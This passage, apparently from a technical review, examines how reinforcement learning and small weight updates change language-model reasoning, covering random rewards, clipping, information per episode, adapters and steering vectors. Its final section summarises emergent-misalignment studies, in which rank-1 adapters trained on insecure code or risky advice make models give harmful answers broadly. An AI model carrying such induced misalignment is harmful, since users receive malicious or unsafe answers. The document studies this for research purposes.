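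Wu and colleagues show why this favors likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6, and is pulled back if it passes either limit. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit has any effect. The token's probability can rise freely but can't fall as freely, so the model becomes surer of what it already tended to write.

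When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared. Accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, depending on the random seed.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Clipping made the model's output less varied, but accuracy could rise whether variety fell or grew. Because results differ so much between seeds, a few runs on each side can easily contradict each other.

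Their experiments also count against contamination as the whole explanation. Random rewards improved QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. The Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before its training broke down around step 150. (Its base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination too, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.)

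Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They define damage as the push towards correct answers that the model would have received from correct rewards, minus the push it actually receives. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected damage is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when 8 are correct, and 1.75 when either 14 or only 2 are correct. The expected push from random rewards is zero in every case, so the formula gives only the size of the lost signal. A strong model loses little because it had little left to learn from correct rewards. That may explain why its accuracy is steadier, but not why it goes up.

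*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### The same model with and without information

Mao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using published checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards. The problems were newly generated, so the model could not have memorized them.

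| Checkpoint | Accuracy before training | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | near zero | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly into mid-training | 13.5% | not compared here | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a further stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. The information in the rewards made a difference of 75 points at the end of ordinary pretraining, but it was useless early in pretraining because there was nothing to select.

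After mid-training began, the gains depended heavily on luck. Four of eight runs reached 59% to 77.5%, and the rest gained much less. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. The mean matters here because picking the best of eight runs by test accuracy can add as many as 3 bits of information from the test answers.

In another experiment, the team trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the older checkpoint, the newer one reached 80% in its best run and the older one 9.5%. The quality of the sampled answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

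Accuracy improved even without real problems. The team replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction is the same for every problem and contains no answers, but it seems to bring out behaviour that training can then strengthen. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce answers more reliably.

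### Can training create new abilities?

Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests used models trained mostly on GSM8K and MATH, which their base models could already partly solve. Longer training on less familiar material might do more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, presents both the selection account and the claim that reinforcement learning finds new solutions when the tasks are unfamiliar and training is long enough. It calls the question unsettled and suggests both may be right, with new behaviour appearing near the limit of what a model can do.

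Repeated selection can in principle reach solutions that the model had almost no chance of finding at the start. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time. It solves a 40-step problem about once in a trillion attempts, a probability that corresponds to 40 bits. Its pass@1,000 would be practically zero, and training on that problem would almost never produce a reward. But it solves two-step problems a quarter of the time and can learn from those. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the 40-step problem in 1.5% of attempts, and training on long problems can begin. At every stage, the reward selects among answers that the model already gives.

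A curriculum orders the training problems by difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary training has nothing to reinforce, even though the model has the most to learn from such problems. It argues that a curriculum can overcome this limit. It proposes testing this by checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

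Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment looks like a small version of this. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's typical score on 5- and 10-step expressions was higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. They think it learned to chain single steps that it could already do well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat its own untrained best of 16. But choosing the best of 16 attempts supplies only about 4 bits of information, so the untrained Qwen model might have matched the trained one if given a few hundred attempts.

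There are other signs of real learning. When Shao and colleagues used correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then gradually less, as its reasoning in plain language improved. With random rewards, it only wrote more code. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger gain in formatting.

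The experiments therefore support selection more strongly than new abilities, but most of them used small models and short runs, where one would expect to see selection. The bit count does not settle the question either, because R1-Zero's rewards could carry up to 5.3 million bits, which is more than enough to choose among existing strategies.

### A millionfold loss of information

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord examines how much a model can learn per unit of computation. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, and an agent working on a long task may write a million tokens before it gets a reward. Ord concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the available information by a factor of 1,000 to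 1,000,000.

The figure of a million tokens comes from tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, with a budget of 16 million tokens, and Ord guesses that about a million of those were output. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports task lengths of up to 27 hours for public models. If output grew in proportion, a single bit would now be spread over 18 million tokens. Task length is also doubling every 3.6 months, instead of the seven that Ord cites. The falling number of bits per token has evidently not stopped progress on long software tasks, though better pretraining may explain part of that progress.

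Ord checks the 3 bits per token by comparing GPT-4's size with its training data. He puts the model at a trillion parameters, with about 30 bits of storage each, and the data at ten trillion tokens, which gives 3 bits per token. Morris and colleagues' measurements suggest that a parameter can hold only about 3.6 bits, in which case the model could have kept at most 0.36 bits per token. The loss of information for million-token episodes would still be several hundred thousandfold.

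Ord thinks models can still get very good at the tasks they train on, but he predicts narrower gains, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew. METR's results also fit this prediction, since AI companies train heavily on software tasks. Wang and colleagues' results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are mixed. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem raised its score from 48.0% to 55.8%, but training on 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%.

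### Bits that are about the task

One could reply to Ord that bits from text and bits from reward are not equally useful. Most of the bits in a text specify its wording and subject, which rarely determine whether a model can do a particular job, while the reward's one bit always records whether the model succeeded. Ord concedes this when he notes that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little to a user.

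The reply correctly describes what the reward measures, but the update also contains noise from the sampled tokens. The reward's aim cannot explain the gains under random rewards either, because those are not aimed at anything.

Self-training, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, is the basis of another argument against counting bits. It trains on every token of a successful answer, so the bit count might seem to imply that it would easily beat policy gradients. If it does worse in practice, the bit count would appear to be wrong.

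However, the two methods should be equal by the bit count, because the verifier still supplies an average of at most one bit per attempt, counting the discarded ones.

Self-training on fresh samples amounts to a policy gradient without a baseline, so its updates are noisier than those of a policy gradient with one. At a pass rate of $p$, the average squared multiplier on an attempt's gradient is $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ with one. When the model succeeds 90% of the time, these are 0.9 and 0.09, so self-training has roughly ten times as much noise for the same average update. At a pass rate of 10%, they are 0.1 and 0.09, so the noise is almost the same. If self-training falls behind, it should therefore do so mainly on problems the model already solves most of the time.

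## How can a small weight update change behaviour so much?

A small weight update can change behaviour a lot if it pushes the output in a direction that matters and the model applies it at every token. Neither condition requires a reward. Supervised training can cause equally drastic changes with equally small adapters, so the limit of one bit per episode cannot be the general explanation.

### Four meanings of "small"

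Researchers call an update small when it has few trained parameters, a low rank, a small norm or a short description in bits. The *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measures how far the weights move. An update can be small in one sense and large in another, as three changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix show.

| Change | Entries changed | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to every entry | 16.8 million | 1 | 4.1 |
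| Add 0.001 to every entry on the diagonal | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.064 |
| Add 5 to a single entry | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Training a single 16-bit number is enough to produce any of these changes if the pattern is fixed in advance. The diagonal change affects only one entry in 4,096 but has the highest possible rank, and the change to a single entry has the largest norm. TinyLoRA's thirteen parameters likewise take up only 208 bits but alter nearly every weight in 196 matrices.

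### Reading one direction and writing another

The list of 4,096 numbers that Llama-3.1-8B passes from block to block for each token is called its *hidden state*. A rank-1 adapter has two trained vectors, $a$ and $b$, and changes the output of a matrix $W$ to

$$y' = Wx + \alpha\, a\,(b^\top x)$$

where $x$ is the matrix's input. The adapter measures how strongly the input points along $b$ and adds $a$ in proportion, so it reads one direction and writes another. If $b$ happened to respond to the end of a calculation step and $a$ favoured words such as "check", the model would check its work more often after such steps and write almost the same text elsewhere. The adapter acts on every token, and its effect carries over to later blocks and, through attention, to later tokens.

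A small change to the hidden state can be enough if it is in the right direction. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by that token's list of numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and their lists differ by 0.027 in each of the 4,096 entries. Moving every entry of the hidden state by 0.02 in the matching direction changes the gap between the scores by 4,096 × 0.02 × 0.027 = 2.2, which turns 50–50 into 90–10. If the signs of those changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, so the gap would typically change by only 0.035 and the odds would be about 51–49.

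Training finds such directions because the gradient points to them. For one token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the rank-1 matrix $g x^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) take this as support for the idea that a single direction dominates reinforcement-learning updates. But the same formula holds for supervised training, and the sum of these gradients over many tokens can have any rank. The sum is close to rank 1 only if the terms resemble each other.

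Ye and colleagues also compared a rank-1 adapter with the strongest component of a full fine-tuning update. The adapter's output vector aligned with that component better than its input vector did, perhaps because inputs vary more with the context. The two updates had almost nothing in common as whole matrices, so rank-1 training doesn't simply recover the strongest direction of full fine-tuning.

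### A few choices per answer

Small changes in probability can have a large effect on long answers. If a solution depends on $k$ choices and the model gets each right with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $q^k$. With five choices, raising $q$ from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from 3% to 59%, and lowering $q$ from 90% to 80% would cut it to 33%. The formula assumes that one wrong choice ruins the answer, so it exaggerates the effect for a model that notices and corrects its mistakes.

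Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for such choices by comparing three models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, which makes four pairs. In each pair, the original model answered the MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, and at every position the team checked which token the trained model would have preferred. The two disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, or 10 to 40 tokens in an answer of 1,000. The original model was unusually uncertain at these positions, with 8 to 13 times the average entropy of the others. The trained model's choice was nearly always among the original's top five candidates, and usually ranked second or third. (The text says that there were no exceptions, but the paper's own table shows them at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.)

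To test whether these choices matter, Akgül and colleagues generated text with the original model but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but it had to, because with greedy decoding the procedure always produces the trained model's answer.

In a more informative experiment, they used the trained model's token only where the original model's entropy was above a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs, came close for another, and clearly improved on the original model for the other two. Random replacements from the top 20 candidates didn't help, though they may have made the text incoherent.

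The team then asked how large an adapter must be to store the whole change. They attached a rank-32 adapter to the attention matrices and trained it to match the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on answers to 100 problems. It reached about the same accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K as that model. This suggests the change is simple, since 100 problems were enough to convey it. The result is weaker evidence that the change fits in a small adapter, because on Qwen2.5-7B this one has about 20 million trained parameters, which could hold some 40 million bits.

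In a further experiment, the model wrote 20 answers to each of 150 problems. The team kept the 50 problems that had both right and wrong answers, and trained an adapter to raise or lower the probability of the tokens at the uncertain positions. Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two published models trained from the same weights with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. The verifier marked only 3,000 answers as right or wrong, so it supplied at most 3,000 bits. The team also got some information from test problems set aside for choosing the threshold and the checkpoint.

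This method multiplies each log-probability by an advantage, so it is essentially a policy gradient on one fixed batch of answers, although Akgül and colleagues call it free of reinforcement learning. The model still learned from rewards, but the result shows how little reward data can be enough.

### Training a single vector

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the model adds to its hidden state at every token. It works like a rank-1 adapter that always reads the same value. It writes in one direction but can't adjust to the context.

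In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per block and left all the original weights unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, they trained 131,072 numbers. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight sampled answers, with training and testing on the same dataset.

| Model | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, vectors | GSM8K, all weights | MATH, untrained | MATH, vectors | MATH, all weights |
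|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors usually came within seven points of full fine-tuning, and in one case beat it by seven. A rank-4 LoRA adapter, which can respond to the context, closed part or most of the gap for the three base models. The near-zero starting scores make the models seem to have learned more than they did, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 56% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-1.5B without further training, using greedy decoding.

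*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, shows what one such vector does. For each block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team trained a vector at that block alone. The vector at the last block closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and full training. No later block can process the change, so this vector can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. It mainly raised the probability that the answer starts with "To", as in "To solve this problem".

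The team then put "To" at the start of every answer without training the model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Picking one token from Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 takes about 17 bits, so 17 bits are enough to produce most of the gain from the vector's 3,584 numbers. Changing the first token can matter this much because everything the model writes after it depends on it.

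The last-block vector had a weaker effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it favoured "Step" as the first word. Vectors at earlier blocks affected more than the first word. In Qwen, the vector at the second-to-last block acted largely through the last block's MLP. It favoured words for procedures, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and the symbols that start Python comments.

Some vectors also work in related models. Sinii and colleagues added the full set of vectors trained on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model to the Instruct version. The Instruct version improved 94% as much as it did with vectors trained on it directly. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

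### What training changes when nothing restricts it

Researchers deliberately make adapters and steering vectors small. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead examined published models in which training could change every weight. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. In R1-Zero, 86% of the 671 billion weights stayed the same, but the remaining 94 billion changed.

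The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices, and their average rank was over 99% of the maximum. An update can be sparse and still have full rank, as the diagonal example shows.

The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the text the model trains on than on the reward. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised learning on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Training on preferred and rejected answers that the model would rarely have written left less than 8% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference: 68.8% of the weights stayed the same without it, and 69.8% with it.

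Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are 0.00006 apart, so an update smaller than half that gap leaves the stored weight unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the learning rate so that such updates would survive rounding, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Rounding can also raise the measured rank, because a rank-1 update usually stops being exactly rank 1 once its entries are rounded separately.

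In five training runs on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and methods, the positions of the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. Rounding doesn't explain this overlap. Zhu and colleagues then transformed the matrices in two blocks of another model without changing what the blocks computed. The overlap fell to chance level in those blocks and stayed high elsewhere. So the positions depend on how the model stores its abilities, as well as on what the model learns in training.

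### One useful direction among thousands

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that the strongest rank-1 component of an update retained nearly all the improvement in reasoning. This is possible even if the update has nearly full rank, because rank counts every direction in which the matrix changes, however slightly. For example, an update with one direction of strength 1 and 4,095 others of strength 0.1 has full rank. Its strongest direction accounts for only 2.4% of the squared norm, but the other 4,095 may contribute little to accuracy on mathematics.

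Without scaling, the rank-1 component would be too weak to have much effect. Ye and colleagues scale it up until its norm equals that of the whole update, by a factor of 6.5 in this example. The result therefore shows that the direction is useful, but not that full fine-tuning improved the model by moving that far along it.

The team also kept only the strongest component during training, replacing each matrix's total change with its scaled rank-1 part every ten steps. Trained this way on a number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received clearly lower training rewards than with ordinary GRPO but scored nearly as well on new puzzles. Ye and colleagues conclude that much of the rest of the update fits the training problems without helping on new ones.

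Keeping only the rank-1 part usually hurt other abilities. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the instruction-following score fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and a safety score from 86.6% to 82.2%. The team infers that the discarded components preserve these abilities. But the original weights are still there, so the cause may instead be the scaling, which pushes the model several times further along one direction than training did.

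Robot models show one way low rank can arise. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) studied models that plan a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in a few steps. Small parts called timestep modules signal the current step to the rest of the network. After reinforcement learning, 6 to 30 directions accounted for 95% of the squared change in these modules, compared with 250 to 650 after ordinary imitation training. The changes to the attention and MLP matrices, however, had high rank.

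Most of the improvement came from the low-rank part of the update, the changes to the timestep modules. Reinforcement learning raised the robots' average success rate across six combinations of model and test from 60.8% to 86.3%. Keeping only the changes to the timestep modules gave 80.9%, while keeping only those to the attention and MLP matrices gave 66.6%.

The low rank came from the small number of timesteps used in reinforcement learning, not from the reward. Imitation training normally uses timesteps from the whole range between 0 and 1, while reinforcement learning uses only the few that occur when the robot acts. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation training to those few timesteps, its updates became low-rank too. The gradient is a sum of terms of the form $g x^\top$, so a matrix that receives only $K$ different inputs gets a gradient of rank at most $K$. The total update can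 have a higher rank because the inputs shift a little during training. Attention and MLP matrices receive a different input for almost every token, so their updates need not have low rank.

### Why TinyLoRA can use the strongest directions

Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing a matrix's *principal weights*, the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Its updates overlapped with these entries less than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the matrices' strongest directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. When reinforcement learning could change only the top half of the weights by this measure, training went worse than with any other selection they tried. When it could change only the lower-ranked and smaller weights, about 70% of the total, training progressed much like ordinary training.

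TinyLoRA changes each matrix only along its two strongest input and output directions, which full fine-tuning tends to avoid. These directions may still be useful. Full fine-tuning can spread a change over billions of less sensitive weights, but an update of only thirteen numbers has to use directions in which a small change has a large effect.

The same sensitivity makes these directions risky. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest components of each matrix, did no better than ordinary LoRA in Zhu and colleagues' tests and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Yin and colleagues saw a similar collapse. TinyLoRA has far fewer coefficients that could do damage, and Morris and colleagues tuned its learning rate for each size. Even so, the poor results for Llama and Mistral suggest that its directions don't suit every model. One could test this explanation by building a version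 of TinyLoRA from each matrix's weaker directions and comparing it with the original at the same number of parameters.

### Staying close to the original answers

An update can also be small in the sense that it changes the model's answers only a little, as measured by KL divergence. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions that stay close to the original model. They found that how much a model forgets depends on the KL divergence on the new task, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both learn the task equally well.

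A short calculation shows how close a solution can be. Suppose the original model solves a problem with probability $p$. Of all the ways to make it always succeed, the one with the smallest KL divergence discards the wrong answers and keeps the relative frequencies of the right ones. Each right answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. For a pass rate of one in eight, that is 3 bits, however long the answers are. If supervised training instead taught the model to always write one particular solution with an original probability of $2^{-200}$, the divergence would be 200 bits. Actual reinforcement learning usually moves further than the minimum, because it also makes some correct answers more likely than others.

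This fits the selection account, in which the model already sometimes produces the right answers. It also fits the sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found after supervised training on a model's own correct answers.

A small change in the answers doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit for a single update. If its KL divergence is at most $K$, the weights move by at most about

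$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the output to any of the directions in which the update can move. But the team also argues that reinforcement learning favours insensitive directions. There $\mu$ is small, so the limit allows large movements. In practice the updates are small in both respects, but the formula alone doesn't explain why.

### The same effect without rewards

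In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with security holes. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter. In a companion paper, Soligo and colleagues took one direction from a misaligned model and used it to make the original model misaligned. Removing that direction from misaligned models made them less misaligned. None of the training in these experiments used rewards.

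In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a second model judge the answers. Misaligned answers became much more common, but training on about 40 examples of good advice removed most of them, and further training on bad advice didn't bring them back. This apparent cure depended on the good answers in the training data being much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched the lengths, training on bad advice could misalign the model again.

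Rank-1 adapters can also change how models describe themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models in a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then asked them about it. None of the training examples described the behaviour. The table shows the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour.

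| Trained behaviour | Rank 1, one matrix | Rank 32, all matrices | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The rank-1 scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever block worked best. Many questions also required a one-word answer, which a single vector can easily influence.

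The insecure-code adapter has about 33,000 trained parameters. If each stores 2 bits, the adapter could hold about 65,000 bits, or 11 bits for each of the 6,000 programs in the standard training set. That is far too little to store the programs, but enough to store a feature they share. A small adapter can therefore change behaviour greatly even when the training data contain far more information than it can hold.

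Rank-1 adapters can also learn useful skills from supervised training. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), an adapter with 676,416 parameters, 0.09% of the model, was trained on worked solutions to spatial puzzles. It solved 196 to 199 of 200 test problems across three runs. Cutting the rank from 16 to 1 hardly changed accuracy, but leaving the worked solutions out of the training targets lowered it.

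A smaller update can have broader effects than a larger one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with a rank-32 adapter and with full fine-tuning. After adapter training, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that an adapter with limited capacity lowers the loss by making the whole model slightly more malicious, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the narrow coding habit. The two methods used different learning rates, and the result doesn't hold for all harmful data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 19% of the answers misaligned.
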